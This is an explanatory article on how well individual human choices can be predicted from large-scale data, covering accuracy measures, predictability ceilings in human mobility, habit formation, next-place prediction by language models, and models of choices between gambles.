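# Predicting one person's choices from large-scale data: what works and where it fails

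## What predicting one person's choice means

Predicting a person's choice means using records of what people do, such as phone locations, card payments, clicks, school marks and survey answers, to forecast something that person has not yet done. The records include the person's own and usually many other people's. Banks forecast who will repay a loan, shops who will reorder, and courts which defendants will get into trouble again before trial. How well this works depends heavily on the choice.

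How predictable a person is depends on what the forecast is about. With a year of location data from someone's phone, a very simple program could forecast where the owner will be at 3 a.m. next Tuesday and nearly always be right, because the answer is nearly always "at home". The same data would be of little use for forecasting whom the owner will marry, because it covers about 365 earlier nights but probably no earlier marriage, and the future spouse may not appear in it at all.

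### Stating the task

A *prediction task* has four parts: a stated outcome, the information available beforehand, the group of people, and the *time horizon*, which is the time between the last recorded information and the outcome. *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2023) uses nearly the same definition and adds the number of cases a model has to learn from. In the task it describes, the outcome was a child's self-reported grade average at age 15. The information was 12,942 survey responses collected between birth and age 9, so the time horizon was six years, and the models learned from 2,121 children in large American cities. Changing any of these parts may make the task much easier or much harder, so forecasting next term's grades from this term's would be a different problem.

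Leaving out part of a claim about prediction causes misunderstandings. In 2010 Northeastern University's press office ran the headline *Human behavior is 93 percent predictable, research shows*. *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility* (Song, Qu and colleagues, 2010) gave that number as an estimated upper limit on how well any method could forecast phone users' locations. The press release itself limits the forecast to the next hour.

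Salganik and Narayanan (2024), in *Limits to prediction*, the introductory notes to a Princeton course, want to reserve the word "prediction" for future events, so guessing a missing word in a text would not count. Researchers who study choices often use the word more loosely, for tests in which they hide some of the answers a person has already given and check whether a model can fill them in. The hidden answers date from about the same time as the others, so nothing has had time to happen to the person in between, and a good score need not carry over to next year.

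### Group rates, probabilities and single people

In *Human Action*, the economist Ludwig von Mises distinguished between knowing how often something happens in a group and knowing whether it will happen to a particular member. A doctor who knows that 70 per cent of people with a disease recover can tell a patient that his chance of recovery is 0.7. For Mises, this describes how often patients in that class recover, and the doctor knows only that this patient belongs to it. If the doctor then learns that the patient is young and vigorous, he may raise the odds to 9 to 1, but that figure still describes a class of patients, only a smaller one.

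Lundberg and colleagues point out that a statistical model must give the same forecast to everyone whose records are identical, and that the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the average outcome of those people. Any one of them can have an outcome far from the average. A girl in their study, whom they call Bella, had a calm early childhood with two employed parents. Salganik and Edin (2024) report in *The unpredictability of life outcomes* that the algorithm forecast a grade average of 3.06 for her, on a scale from 1 to 4, but her actual average was 1.50. Her father had died after the last survey the algorithm could use.

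Whether a miss like that shows that the forecast was bad depends on the kind of forecast. A yes/no forecast ("this patient will recover") is right or wrong each time, but a probability has to be tested on many cases. One death does not refute a forecast of 0.7, which implies that about three such patients in ten will die. If a doctor gives 0.7 to a hundred patients and 68 recover, the results fit the forecast. If 40 recover, the figure was wrong, because chance would almost never produce such a gap. The exception is a forecast of exactly 0 or 1, which a single counterexample refutes. The forecast of Bella's grades was an average, so the evidence for or against the algorithm is also its misses across all the children.

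### Baselines and skill

Suppose 950 of 1,000 shoppers buy milk every week, and the other 50 buy it irregularly and will buy none next week. The rule "everyone buys milk" will be right for 95% of the shoppers next week, but it can't distinguish one shopper from another because it gives the same answer for all of them. A company could therefore truthfully advertise a milk model as 95% accurate even if the model had learned nothing about individual shoppers.

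Forecasters compare a model with a *baseline*, a simple rule such as the average, the most common answer or "same as last time". *Skill* is how much better the model does than a stated baseline. A model with 96% accuracy has a skill of one percentage point over a baseline with 95% accuracy. The idea comes from weather forecasting, where a complicated model has to predict better than "tomorrow will be like today" and the historical average for the date.

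Beating a baseline is informative only if the baseline is sensible. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used childhood data up to age 9 to predict, among other outcomes, people's height at 15. On a scale where 1 is perfect, their best procedure scored 0.62, well above the 0.33 scored by a baseline that used only the child's sex. But when they added the child's height percentile at age 9 to the baseline, it also scored 0.62.

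### The measures

Overall accuracy can hide how well a model finds a rare outcome. In the milk example, suppose the shop wants to find the 50 shoppers in 1,000 who will skip milk. The share of people for whom an outcome occurs is its *base rate*, here 5%. A model flags 40 shoppers, and 20 of them do skip milk. Its *precision*, the share of predicted cases that occur, is 20 out of 40, or 0.5. Its *recall*, the share of occurring cases that it predicted, is 20 out of 50, or 0.4. Its *F1*, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is about 0.44. The model wrongly flags 20 shoppers and misses 30, so its accuracy is 95%. Predicting that everyone buys milk is just as accurate but finds none of the shoppers who skip it.

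*R² on held-out data* is the share of variation a model explains among people it did not learn from. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the model's total squared error to the total squared error from predicting the training-data average for everyone. Predicting that average scores 0, a perfect model scores 1, and a model that predicts worse than the average does scores below 0.

Suppose half the patients of Mises's doctor are young and half are older, and that 90% of the young patients recover and 50% of the older ones do. If recovery counts as 1 and death as 0, forecasting 0.7 for everyone gives an average squared error of 0.21. Forecasting 0.9 for the young and 0.5 for the old reduces the error to 0.17, so R² is 1 − 0.17/0.21, or about 0.19. The best forecasts of the children's grades also reached 0.19. That score is low, but most patients would want to know which group they are in. A forecast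 with a low R² can still give useful information about groups, though the low R² does mean that individual outcomes remain mostly uncertain.

*Correlation across people* runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether people with higher forecasts also tend to have higher outcomes. Its square is the largest share of the variation in outcomes that a straight-line rescaling of the forecasts could explain, so a correlation of 0.5 corresponds to 25%. Correlation is unaffected by constant errors, so a model that overestimates everyone's weekly spending by exactly $20 has a correlation of 1 even though it is wrong about every person.

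*Test–retest consistency* is how often people give the same answer when asked the same question again later. If 82 out of 100 people repeat their answer, it is 82%. A model's accuracy can be higher than this. If each person has a usual answer to a yes/no question and gives it nine times in ten, independently each time, their answers in two sittings will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), but a model that always predicted the usual answer would be right 90% of the time. Some researchers divide a model's accuracy by the consistency, which turns 70% into 85%, and readers who miss the division will mistake the ratio for the share of answers the model predicted correctly.

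In that example, 90% is the *predictability ceiling*, the best score any method could reach on the given task with the given information. *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (2026) gives a general limit for choices among M options, using entropy, a measure in bits of how uncertain an outcome is. If H bits of uncertainty remain once the forecaster has all the available information, every method has an error rate of at least (H − 1)/log₂M. With 16 brands on the shelf and 3 bits remaining, the error rate is at least (3 − 1)/4, so no method can name the right brand more than half the time. The true ceiling may be lower. For example, if the 3 bits come from eight equally likely brands, the best guess is right one time in eight.

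The ceiling on prediction accuracy depends on the task and changes with the available information. Lundberg and colleagues therefore separate *irreducible error*, which remains at the ceiling, from *learning error*, which a better method could remove.

### Scoring on people and periods the model has not seen

A table of what each shopper bought last week will "predict" last week's purchases perfectly, but it can't predict what a new customer will buy. Flexible models can do something similar without anyone intending it, by fitting chance patterns in the data they learned from. This is called overfitting, and the only way to detect it is to test the models on other data.

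A model's score on people held out of training can still be too high if the same people were used to choose the model. Cantrell and colleagues trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome, and with that many, a few will do well on any test sample by luck. They therefore used separate data for training, for choosing the best model and for the final evaluation.

Another problem is leakage, where something in the data gives the answer away. Salganik and Narayanan repeat an old story, which they call apocryphal, about a program that could tell Russian tanks from American ones. The program was detecting the weather, because someone had photographed the Russian tanks on a cloudy day and the American ones on a sunny day.

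A model that predicts well for new people from the same year has found a pattern that holds across people, but the pattern may not last. Salganik and Narayanan give the example of influenza models from before 2020, which may need adjusting because covid-19 changed how people respond to epidemics. Cantrell and colleagues had only one cohort of children, all measured at about the same age, and they expect that a model used in practice in a later period could do worse than it did in their tests.

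Scores from different tasks are hard to compare. If book sales were easier to forecast than film revenues, the reason might be the data that publishers collect, or a small choice in how the researchers defined success. In *Prediction and explanation in social systems*, Hofman, Sharma and Watts ask for more standard ways of evaluating predictions and a better account of the theoretical limits. Narayanan and Salganik, who both teach at Princeton, disagree about whether anyone will be able to rank fields by how predictable they are. By 2024 Narayanan had given up on that goal, but Salganik had not.

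### Two claims about people

The optimistic claim is that enough data makes people transparent. Chris Anderson, then the editor of *Wired*, gave an early version in *End of Theory* (2008): "With enough data, the numbers speak for themselves." The historian Yuval Noah Harari treats the same claim as a warning in *Read Yuval Harari's blistering warning to Davos in full* (2020), arguing that biological knowledge, computing power and data will allow a system to understand people better than they understand themselves, and so to predict their feelings and decisions. The company Simile has made the claim its business plan, and in *The Simulation Company* it announces a model that "predicts human behavior in any situation". Dina (2026) reports in *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers* that investors valued Simile at $2 billion in July 2026, and that the company aims to model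 all eight billion people on earth and claims 85–99% accuracy. The meaning of that range depends on the questions, the baseline, and whether the model is scored on group averages or on single people's answers.

Raicu, in *Pride, Prejudice, and Predictions about People* (2021), uses an example from Jane Austen to dispute the claim. Elizabeth Bennet has met Mr. Darcy many times and heard a good deal about him, and his marriage proposal still stuns her. But as Raicu says, Elizabeth's information was limited and some of it came from Darcy's enemies, so someone optimistic about prediction can answer that she needed better data.

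In *The Ultimate Foundation of Economic Science*, Mises wrote that in human action "there are no constant relations between any factors". Physicists can measure a constant and reuse it, but on his view statistics about people only record what certain people did at a certain place and time. He still thought some prediction was possible. In *Human Action* he says that a fall in demand for a good will, other things being equal, lower its price, but that nobody can calculate by how much.

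Mises also held that frequencies don't apply to human decisions because each one is unique, and gave the American presidential election of 1944 as his example. This part of his case seems weak. We can score a forecaster by collecting many forecasts about unique events and checking how often those given a probability of 0.7 came true. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent twenty years testing experts' political forecasts. Mises himself allowed that a football team's past victories count in its favour when it plays tomorrow.

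His claim about constants is harder to dismiss, because a regularity that has held for years can still stop. Researchers can test it, though, by scoring a model on a later period to see how much of its skill remains. They can test the optimistic claim by adding more data and checking whether the scores on unseen people climb towards 1 or level off well below it. Neither test is final, since an optimist can always ask for more data and a sceptic can keep waiting for the regularity to break.

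## Habit and everyday movement

The best evidence for the optimistic claim comes from things people do without much thought, such as washing their hands at work or travelling to the office. Many of these are habits, a word psychologists use more narrowly than other people do. *Investigating the relation between positive affective responses and exercise instigation habits*, a field study of exercise, uses a common definition, in which a habit is a process where a cue triggers an impulse to do what the person has learned to do in response to it. For example, when a man locks his front door every morning without deciding to, the cue is the door closing behind him.

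Almost any part of a recurring situation can become a cue. *Theory-based habit modeling for enhancing behavior prediction in behavior change support systems* describes how a rodent in a cage learns by trial and error that pressing a lever brings food. It also comes to associate the cage itself with pressing, and this link between context and behaviour is the habit. Changing the context can therefore break the habit. *Context Stability in Habit Building Increases Automaticity and Goal Attainment* gives the example of Facebook, whose users posted less after the company changed the platform's design. The drop was especially clear among frequent posters.

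Habits leave a pattern in records because the records often include the cue. A phone log, for example, contains the time, the day, the place and what the person did just before. If some combination of these sets off a behaviour, the two will appear together hundreds of times, and a model can learn the pairing even though the log doesn't contain the person's reasons. Much of daily life may be like this. In a 2002 study of people's daily experiences, the psychologist Wendy Wood and her colleagues found that about 43% of what people did each day was done out of habit.

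### Watching habits form

Buyalskaya and colleagues (2023), in *What can machine learning teach us about habit formation?*, used this pairing of context and behaviour to measure how long habits take to form. Their data included over 12 million observations of gym attendance, recorded when members swiped a badge to get in, and over 40 million of hand washing in hospitals, recorded by radio badges that staff wore. According to Caltech's *No magic number for time it takes to form habits*, the gym records cover more than 30,000 members over four years, and the hospital records cover more than 3,000 staff across almost 100 shifts.

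The researchers fitted a separate regression for each person, keeping only the context variables that help predict that person's behaviour. One member's visits might depend mainly on the day of the week, and another's on how long ago she last went. The researchers then tracked how well context predicted behaviour over time. Someone who is forming a habit should become more predictable and then level off, so the time until that happens is an estimate of how long the habit took to form.

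Katy Milkman, one of the researchers, explains in Knowledge at Wharton's *What machine learning reveals about forming a healthy habit* that hand washing took weeks on average to become a habit and going to the gym took months. People varied so much that the team could not be more precise, and Milkman takes this as further evidence against any "magic number" of days needed to form one. ScienceAlert reports that gymgoers were less likely to return the longer they had stayed away, while the time of day made little difference.

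Hand-washing habits form in weeks and gym habits in months, perhaps partly because exercise is more complex. In *Habits, Quick and Easy*, people rated 25 behaviours for complexity, and exercise was rated the most complex while hand washing was among the simplest. The number of repetitions may also contribute to the gap. The hospital data average about 130 observations per worker per shift, so a few weeks on a ward could offer more chances to practise than several months of gym membership.

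One weakness of the hospital result, which Buyalskaya points out in Medical Xpress' *No magic number for time it takes to form habits* (2023), is that some workers may have had the habit before they got badges. The team assumed that the arrival of the badges was a shock after which people had to build the habit again. People can also be predictable without having a habit. A member who never goes to the gym is perfectly predictable, though no cue triggers their absence.

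One finding suggests that the method does pick up habits in the psychologists' sense. Gymgoers were much less sensitive to an intervention once their attendance had become regular enough for the model to detect. This is what one would expect if the context were prompting them to go, without a fresh weighing of reasons each time. It also makes established habits easier to predict, since a small change in incentives won't upset the forecast, though a change of job or gym still might.

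### From phone records to 93%

Phone networks hold far more data on movement than gyms do on exercise, and Song and colleagues used phone data to estimate the 93% ceiling.

The researchers started with three months of phone billing records. Each time a customer used the phone, the network logged the nearest tower, locating them to within about 3 square kilometres. From around 10 million customers, the researchers selected 50,000 who had visited more than two towers and used the phone at least once every two hours on average. They divided the three months into hours and recorded each person's tower for every hour in which that person used the phone.

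For a typical user, the data showed no tower for about 70% of the hours. The researchers estimated how a person's entropy changed as more hours went missing, then extrapolated back to a complete record. They checked the method on 100 people whose location they had for every hour, and it worked well as long as fewer than 80% of the hours were missing. They dropped the 5,000 people with the patchiest records, which left 45,000.

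They then computed three entropies for each person. Suppose a woman is at home for the same 16 hours every day and at work for the other 8.

- The *random entropy* depends only on how many places she visits. She has two, so it is log₂2, or 1 bit.
- The *uncorrelated entropy* also takes into account how much time she spends in each. She is at home two thirds of the time, which makes her slightly easier to guess, and the figure falls to 0.92 bits.
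- The *actual entropy* also takes into account the order and timing of her visits. Hers is 0, because anyone who has seen a few days of her record knows where she will be at every hour.

For real users, the random entropy was typically about 6 bits, the same as for a person choosing at random among 64 places. The actual entropy was typically 0.8 bits, which corresponds to choosing among 2^0.8, or 1.74, places. Knowing the order in which a person visits places therefore removes most of the uncertainty that remains when one knows only how many places she visits.

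The actual entropy is hard to compute directly because it depends on the probability of every possible sequence of places. Song and colleagues used the Lempel–Ziv estimator, a method from data compression. For each hour in the record, it finds the shortest run of places starting at that hour that has not occurred earlier. These runs are longer for people with regular lives, who repeat long stretches. The entropy is roughly the base-2 logarithm of the number of hours in the record, divided by the average length of these runs. Three months contain about 2,160 hours, and log₂ of that is about 11.1, so an entropy of 0.8 bits means that the shortest new runs averaged about 14 hours.

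The last step, from entropy to a ceiling, uses a result from information theory called Fano's inequality. Let P be the probability that the best possible guess is right, and N the number of places the person visits. Some uncertainty comes from whether the guess is right at all. This is H(P) = −P log₂P − (1 − P) log₂(1 − P). The rest comes from not knowing where the person is when the guess is wrong, and it is greatest when the other N − 1 places are all equally likely. So the entropy S can be at most

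H(P) + (1 − P) log₂(N − 1).

For any P better than a blind guess, this expression gets smaller as P grows, because choices that are easy to guess can't have high entropy. The measured entropy S therefore sets an upper limit on P, which is the value at which the expression equals S.

With S = 0.8 and N = 64, log₂63 is 5.98. Trying P = 0.92 gives 0.40 + 0.08 × 5.98, or 0.88, which is too high. Trying P = 0.93 gives 0.37 + 0.07 × 5.98, or 0.78, which is slightly too low. The solution is about 0.928, and that is the famous 93%. (The simpler bound on the error rate, (H − 1)/log₂M, is no help here, because 0.8 is less than 1.)

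Song and colleagues were most surprised by how little the figure varied. Nobody in the sample had a ceiling below 80%. People who regularly covered hundreds of kilometres were as predictable as people who stayed within 10, and age and gender made no difference. But the typical ceiling fell to about 30% when the researchers used the uncorrelated entropy, which ignores the order in which people visited places.

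Nobody had predicted people's locations with 93% accuracy, and Song and colleagues wrote that making such predictions was beyond their goals. They did test one simple rule, which was to guess the place the person had visited most often at that hour of the week. These guesses were right about 70% of the time overall and about 90% at night. They were least accurate around lunchtime and between 6 and 7 p.m., when people are on the move. Guessing at random among a person's places would be right 1.6% of the time.

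Even the rule's 70% score is probably a little high. Three months contain about thirteen Mondays, and with 70% of the hours missing, a slot such as Monday from 8 to 9 a.m. would have only about four known locations. The researchers used the most common of these as the rule's guess and scored it on the same locations, so the rule would probably do worse on the following three months.

### The next hour and the next place

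A person who is at home now will usually still be at home in an hour. That makes the next hour easy to forecast, so it is unclear how much of the 93% reflects movement.

Cuttone, Lehmann and González (2016), in *Understanding Predictability and Exploration in Human Mobility*, set two prediction tasks using data from 454 students at the Technical University of Denmark. The students' phones had logged their location every 15 minutes for between three months and a year, with a median error of about 20 metres, which is far more precise than phone-tower data. In the first task, they divided the map into squares of 50 by 50 metres and predicted which square a student would be in 15 minutes later. In the second, they grouped stops of more than 15 minutes into places about the size of a large building and predicted which place the student would go to next, so staying put was never a possible answer.

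The ceiling on accuracy for predicting the next 15 minutes was about 0.95, estimated with the same method Song and colleagues used. The main model was a Markov chain, which guesses the location that has most often followed the current one. It was right about 70% of the time, but the rule "the student will stay where she is" did just as well, and the two scores had a correlation of 0.993 across students. The Markov chain had learned to predict that people stay put.

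For the next place, the ceiling dropped to 0.68 and the Markov chain was right only about 40% of the time. That was still about ten percentage points better than always guessing the student's most frequent place. A regression that also used the hour of the week did slightly better but stayed below 45%. Adding data on calls, text messages and nearby phones made practically no difference.

Ikanovic and Mollgaard (2016), in *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility*, independently reached almost the same figures, with an upper limit of 71.1% on predicting a person's next place and a Markov chain that was right 39.8% of the time. The two teams defined a place quite differently, so the agreement shows that the result doesn't depend on details of method. It is weaker evidence about people in general, because both teams used data from the same Danish project. Cuttone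 and colleagues warn that students have no single workplace, change classrooms several times a week and may explore more than other people.

Ikanovic and Mollgaard also ran their analysis at roughly the resolution that Song and colleagues had used, with hourly steps and squares 1.7 kilometres wide. The ceiling on accuracy was 95.5%, and predicting that a person would stay put was right 88.3% of the time. No method could therefore beat that simple rule, which uses no history, by more than about seven percentage points. They argue that the earlier work had mixed two questions, how long a person will stay and where they will go next, and that the high ceiling mostly reflects how predictable staying is.

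The size of the area matters in the same way. Cuttone and colleagues found that accuracy for the next time step rose sharply as they enlarged the squares from 50 metres to 5 kilometres. They also cite a study of phone users in Côte d'Ivoire in which Markov chains predicted where people would end the day with more than 90% accuracy, but the locations were whole prefectures, which are about the size of counties. Someone planning for an epidemic may need only the prefecture. An advertiser who wants to reach people before they choose a café needs the building, and the accuracy achieved for that task is closer to 40%.

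Some people are a little harder to predict than others. In the Danish data, the ceiling on predicting a person's next place was lower for people who effectively chose among more places (correlation −0.26). It had no relation to how far they typically travelled, which agrees with the 2010 result. Extroverts were slightly less predictable (−0.13), and the other four personality traits showed no significant relation. Both correlations are weak, so a personality test would help little in identifying whose movements a model can forecast.

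### Trouble with the ceilings

A ceiling on accuracy is useful mainly for deciding where more work would help. In their review *Predictability of Complex Systems*, Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025) explain that a large gap between the ceiling and the best existing method leaves room for improvement, while a small gap means that further work would bring little benefit. By that reasoning, a ceiling of about 70% for predicting someone's next place and an accuracy of about 40% would justify trying to build better models. But this depends on the ceiling being right, and researchers have found errors that make it too high and others that make it too low.

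*A Refined Limit on the Predictability of Human Mobility* (Smith, Wieser and colleagues, 2014) showed that the original calculation set the ceiling too high. When a guess is wrong, the calculation treats all of a person's other places as equally likely, even a holiday cottage 500 kilometres away that nobody could reach within the hour. Smith and colleagues replaced N, the person's total number of places, with the largest number of different places the person had ever gone to directly from any one location. For the typical user, with 0.8 bits of entropy and 64 places, the ceiling would fall from about 0.93 to 0.91 if she could reach only 16 of them in one step.

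The correction is larger for people with higher entropy and for finer maps. Smith and colleagues tested it on GPS records of 42 people, counting only time during journeys, which excludes most of the time people spent in one place. At about the resolution of the phone study, the correction lowered the ceiling from 81–86% to 74–81%. With squares about 100 metres across and hourly steps, it lowered the ceiling from 68% to 45%, though only 24 people had enough data for that test.

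Another mistake was mixing logarithm bases. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2018), in *On Predictability of Time Series*, pointed out that the 2010 paper didn't specify which logarithm to use in the Lempel–Ziv estimator, and that many later researchers had used the natural logarithm there and base 2 in Fano's inequality. This understates the entropy by about 30%, so the ceiling on predictability comes out too high. In records of whom 22 participants in Bucharest met, the mismatch raised the average ceiling from 0.39 to 0.63. The team also tested the method on artificial sequences of known predictability and found that, even with matching logarithms, it overestimates the predictability of very random ones.

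These errors all make people look more predictable than they are, but Kulkarni, Mahalunkar and colleagues (2019) found the opposite in *Examining the Limits of Predictability of Human Mobility*. They used the usual method to estimate predictability ceilings for three collections of location data and got 0.50, 0.65 and 0.43. They then trained recurrent neural networks, which can use information from much earlier in a sequence, and the best ones scored 0.72, 0.72 and 0.66. No method can beat a true ceiling on the same task, so either the estimates were too low or the scores and ceilings referred to slightly different tasks.

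Kulkarni and colleagues blame the entropy estimates. The Lempel–Ziv method approaches the true entropy only as the record becomes very long, and they argue that it misses connections between events that are far apart. Suppose a man visits his mother on the first Sunday of each month. The hundreds of entries between visits vary slightly from month to month, so the method finds few exact repeats and treats the visit as unpredictable. A network that has learned to use entries from four or five weeks earlier could predict it. Overestimating the entropy makes the calculated ceiling on predictability too low.

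More recent work estimates the irreducible error directly instead of using entropy. This is the *Bayes error*, the error rate of the best possible classifier, and the ceiling on accuracy is 1 minus that rate. One way to estimate the Bayes error is to find moments when the recent histories were nearly identical and count how often the next place was the same. If it was the same nine times in ten, the ceiling for that history is about 90%.

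Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *BER-PEF*, compared several Bayes-error estimators with the entropy method on four data sets. Because nobody knows the true ceiling on prediction accuracy for real people, they tested the estimates by replacing a known share of the true next places with random ones, from none up to 90%. The true ceiling must fall as that share rises, so a good estimate should fall with it. On check-ins from New York and Tokyo, they also compared the estimates with the accuracy of the best of three prediction models. Over all levels of replacement, the entropy method's ceiling was on average about 0.44 higher than that accuracy, while the best Bayes-error estimate was within about 0.01 of it.

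That looks like a big improvement, and it suggests that much of the apparent room for better models was an artefact of the old method. The gap may be small because the models have nearly reached the ceiling. But the estimates use histories encoded by a neural network that the team had trained on the same prediction task, so they may miss whatever the network missed, which could make the models look closer to the ceiling than they are. Such a ceiling also applies only to one way of describing the past. In the same experiments, giving the model the time and the type of each place raised its accuracy in New York from 0.36 to about 0.40.

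### Places people have never been

The simple methods all choose among places the person has already visited, so they are always wrong about a first visit. A better estimate of entropy would not fix this. Researchers call a first visit an *exploration* and any other visit a *return*.

Cuttone and colleagues found that 20–25% of the students' stops were at places they had not visited before. Over the whole period, a student went only once to about 70% of the places she visited. Students kept visiting around four new places a week, and by the end of a year the average student had been to almost 200 places. The best model did worse for students who had visited more places.

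Predicting which new place someone will visit is very hard, so the researchers tried the easier task of predicting only whether the next stop would be new. Their best model had a precision of 0.3 and a recall of 0.65, for an F1 of about 0.41, compared with about 0.2 for random guessing at the base rate. It identified about two thirds of the visits to new places but raised more than two false alarms for each one it identified. Some of the patterns it used make intuitive sense. People often go somewhere new right after visiting certain locations, such as a central station, and visits to new places tend to come in bursts and at particular times of the week.

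Wang, Carroll and colleagues (2026), in *What Personal Information Improves LLM-Based Next-Location Prediction?*, tested how well large language models predict where residents of Shenzhen will go next. The models were given up to six earlier days of a person's stops, plus the stops before 2 p.m. on the Monday being predicted, and had to pick the next place from a list of 100. In the main test, a model from OpenAI's GPT-5 series was right 5.6% of the time with no earlier days and 18.5% with six. A simple rule that ranks places by how often and then how recently the person has been there was right 33% of the time.

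In 44.7% of cases the person went somewhere new. The language model predicted 0.4% of these correctly, which is worse than picking from the list at random, and the simple rule predicted none. The share of new places is about twice as high as among the Danish students, but the two numbers aren't comparable because Wang and colleagues had only one week of data, so a café that someone visits every fortnight could count as new.

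Adding a person's age, gender, occupation and income made no detectable difference to the model's accuracy, regardless of how much of their movement history it had. The model did use these details, because giving it another person's lowered its accuracy by 5.4 percentage points. For forecasting where a particular person will go, a few days of their own movements are more useful than a demographic profile.

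When a model picks from a list, its accuracy depends on the wrong answers in that list. The 18.5% accuracy in this study comes from lists in which the 99 wrong answers were places close to the person's current location. When Wang and colleagues instead used popular places from across the city, the same model's accuracy on the same 300 people rose from 21.7% to 64.3%. The popular places were typically 18 kilometres away and the true destination less than one, so choosing the nearest place on the list was right 65% of the time across the full benchmark. Neither test measures how often the model would name the right place if it could choose from the whole city.

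Simulations of city traffic have trouble with unusual journeys too. When planners can't get real people's location data, they often simulate travellers from population statistics. *Do simulated agents move like people?* (LaRock, Zhang and Hackl, 2026) compares about 54,000 simulated journeys in the Paris region with about 51,000 real ones on the same road network. The simulated journeys followed more predictable routes, included too few long trips and reached 36% of the network's junctions and other points, compared with 45% for the real journeys. A planner who relied on the simulation would overestimate how regular people's movements are.

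Cuttone and colleagues suspect that location history alone will never be enough to predict where someone goes next, and that a good forecast may also need email, social media, calendars and class schedules. This seems right for many first visits to a place. A dentist's appointment, for example, may be in a person's calendar for weeks before the visit appears in their location history. Other first visits, such as stepping into a shop to get out of the rain, are in no record beforehand.

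## Choices from a fixed list: gambles, groceries and clicks

Location models can't predict a person's first visit to a place because they choose only among places the person has already visited. Many everyday choices don't have this problem. A participant in a gambling experiment picks machine A or machine B, a grocery shopper often buys what she has bought before, and a web user either clicks on an advertisement or doesn't.

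Prediction works best on such choices when the list of options is short and known, which leaves few ways to be wrong. It also needs many similar past cases. If 16 people have faced a choice and opinion is evenly split, the recorded share who chose A will typically be about 12 percentage points off the true share, but with 1,600 people it will be off by about one. Quick feedback helps because the forecaster can correct mistakes in time. The setting also has to be stable, or last month's frequencies won't apply next month.

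These conditions mainly reduce learning error. The irreducible error remains, partly because the same person can choose differently on two occasions.

### What most people choose

*Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019) introduced choices13k, a collection of 242,879 judgments on 13,006 gambling problems, with an average of 16 people per problem. Each participant, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, faced 20 problems and earned $0.75 plus 10% of the winnings from one of them. In a problem that *SimBench* (2025) reproduces, machine A has a 95% chance of paying $26 and otherwise loses $1, while machine B has a 95% chance of paying $21 and otherwise pays $23. A pays $24.65 on average and B pays $21.10, but B never pays less than $21.

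In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) analysed 9,831 problems in which people chose between gambles. They trained neural networks on about 9,000 of the problems and tested the networks on the rest. The networks predicted the share of people who would choose each gamble, not what any one person would choose. If 60 out of 100 people choose A, a prediction of 60% is perfect, but the best guess for each person is A, which is wrong for 40 of them.

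The researchers compared networks that had more or less freedom in combining payoffs and probabilities. The most restricted network followed expected utility theory, in which a person converts each payoff into its personal value, multiplies that by the payoff's probability and adds up the results. This network learned only the curve that turns dollars into value. On 81.4% of the unseen problems, it correctly predicted which gamble most participants chose. Prospect theory adds a second curve because people distort probabilities, for instance by giving too much weight to small ones. A network with both curves scored 82.3%, and one that could use all the information about both gambles in any way scored 84.8%.

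The last gain suggests that people judge a gamble partly by what they could have had instead. Peterson and colleagues then built a simpler model that mixes two value curves and two probability curves according to the problem. It scored 84.2%, almost as high as the unrestricted network. Even a perfect model would probably score below 100%, because so few people answered each problem that some of the recorded majorities must be due to chance.

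Later work has found much simpler models with similar scores. *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) reports that an automated search for formulas found a version of prospect theory that scored 82.4% on choices13k, almost the same as the 2021 network with two curves. That network had learned most of what this kind of theory can predict about majority choices.

Theory matters more when there is less data. Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning*, describe a tournament in which teams learned from 210 gambling problems and forecast choice rates in 60 new ones. The only submission that used no behavioural theory came 16th out of 20. The winner combined machine learning with the forecasts of a psychological model called BEAST, and a purely behavioural model came second. Peterson and colleagues also found that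 theory helped when they trained on small samples, but with thousands of problems their flexible networks overtook the human-made theories.

Plonsky and colleagues measure a model's skill by the number of people one would have to observe before their average choice predicted the next person's choice better than the model does. The winning model scored about 24. That is impressive for problems nobody had yet tried on people, but observing 24 strangers still shows only what people in general tend to do.

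The tournament had a separate track for predicting particular people's choices. Peterson and colleagues also tried this by adjusting their mixed model to each participant's earlier choices. The adjusted model's average squared error was 0.058, against 0.063 for the best standard form of prospect theory after the same adjustment, a small improvement of about 8%.

### How much of the predictable part a theory captures

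A low score on gambles can mean that the theory is poor or that people vary a lot. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, separate the two with a measure they call *completeness*:

(naive error − model error) / (naive error − best attainable error)

Completeness is the share of the possible improvement over a simple baseline that a model achieves. The possible improvement is the gap between the baseline's error, called the naive error, and the lowest attainable error, called the irreducible error.

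Their main example uses 8,906 answers from 179 students in Zurich, who stated the smallest sure payment they would prefer to each of 50 lotteries. The baseline forecast was the lottery's average payoff, and its mean squared error was 103.81. Cumulative prospect theory, a later version of prospect theory, had an error of 67.38. To estimate the best attainable error, the researchers used a lookup table that forecasts, for each lottery, the average answer other students gave. Its error was 65.58. The completeness of prospect theory is therefore

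(103.81 − 67.38) / (103.81 − 65.58) = 36.43 / 38.23, or about 95%.

Expected utility theory had an error of 99.67, which makes it only 11% complete.

"95% complete" means that the theory achieves about 95% of the lookup table's improvement over the baseline, not that it predicts 95% of what people do. The theory removes about 35% of the baseline's squared error, and the lookup table removes only 37%. Most of the remaining error comes from differences between students who saw the same lottery, and no forecast that uses only the lottery's payoffs and probabilities can remove it. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest grouping people by their answers to other lotteries and making a separate forecast for each group, which could also lower the best attainable error.

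Completeness also makes it easier to compare tasks. A model of how people reason about their opponents predicted the wrong move 49% of the time in one set of simple games and 28% of the time in another. Random guessing among the three moves would be wrong about 66% of the time in both. The lookup table was wrong 41% of the time in the first set and 27% in the second, so the model was 68% complete in the first and 97% complete in the second. In the second set, almost no improvement is possible without new information. When people tried to invent random coin flips, the best model was only 24% complete, so most of the regularity in their answers was still unexplained.

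The lookup table needs many answers to each question. The Zurich data have about 178 per lottery, but a table built from questions that each person answers only once would be useless. Completeness also applies only to the questions asked, and these lotteries all had two outcomes.

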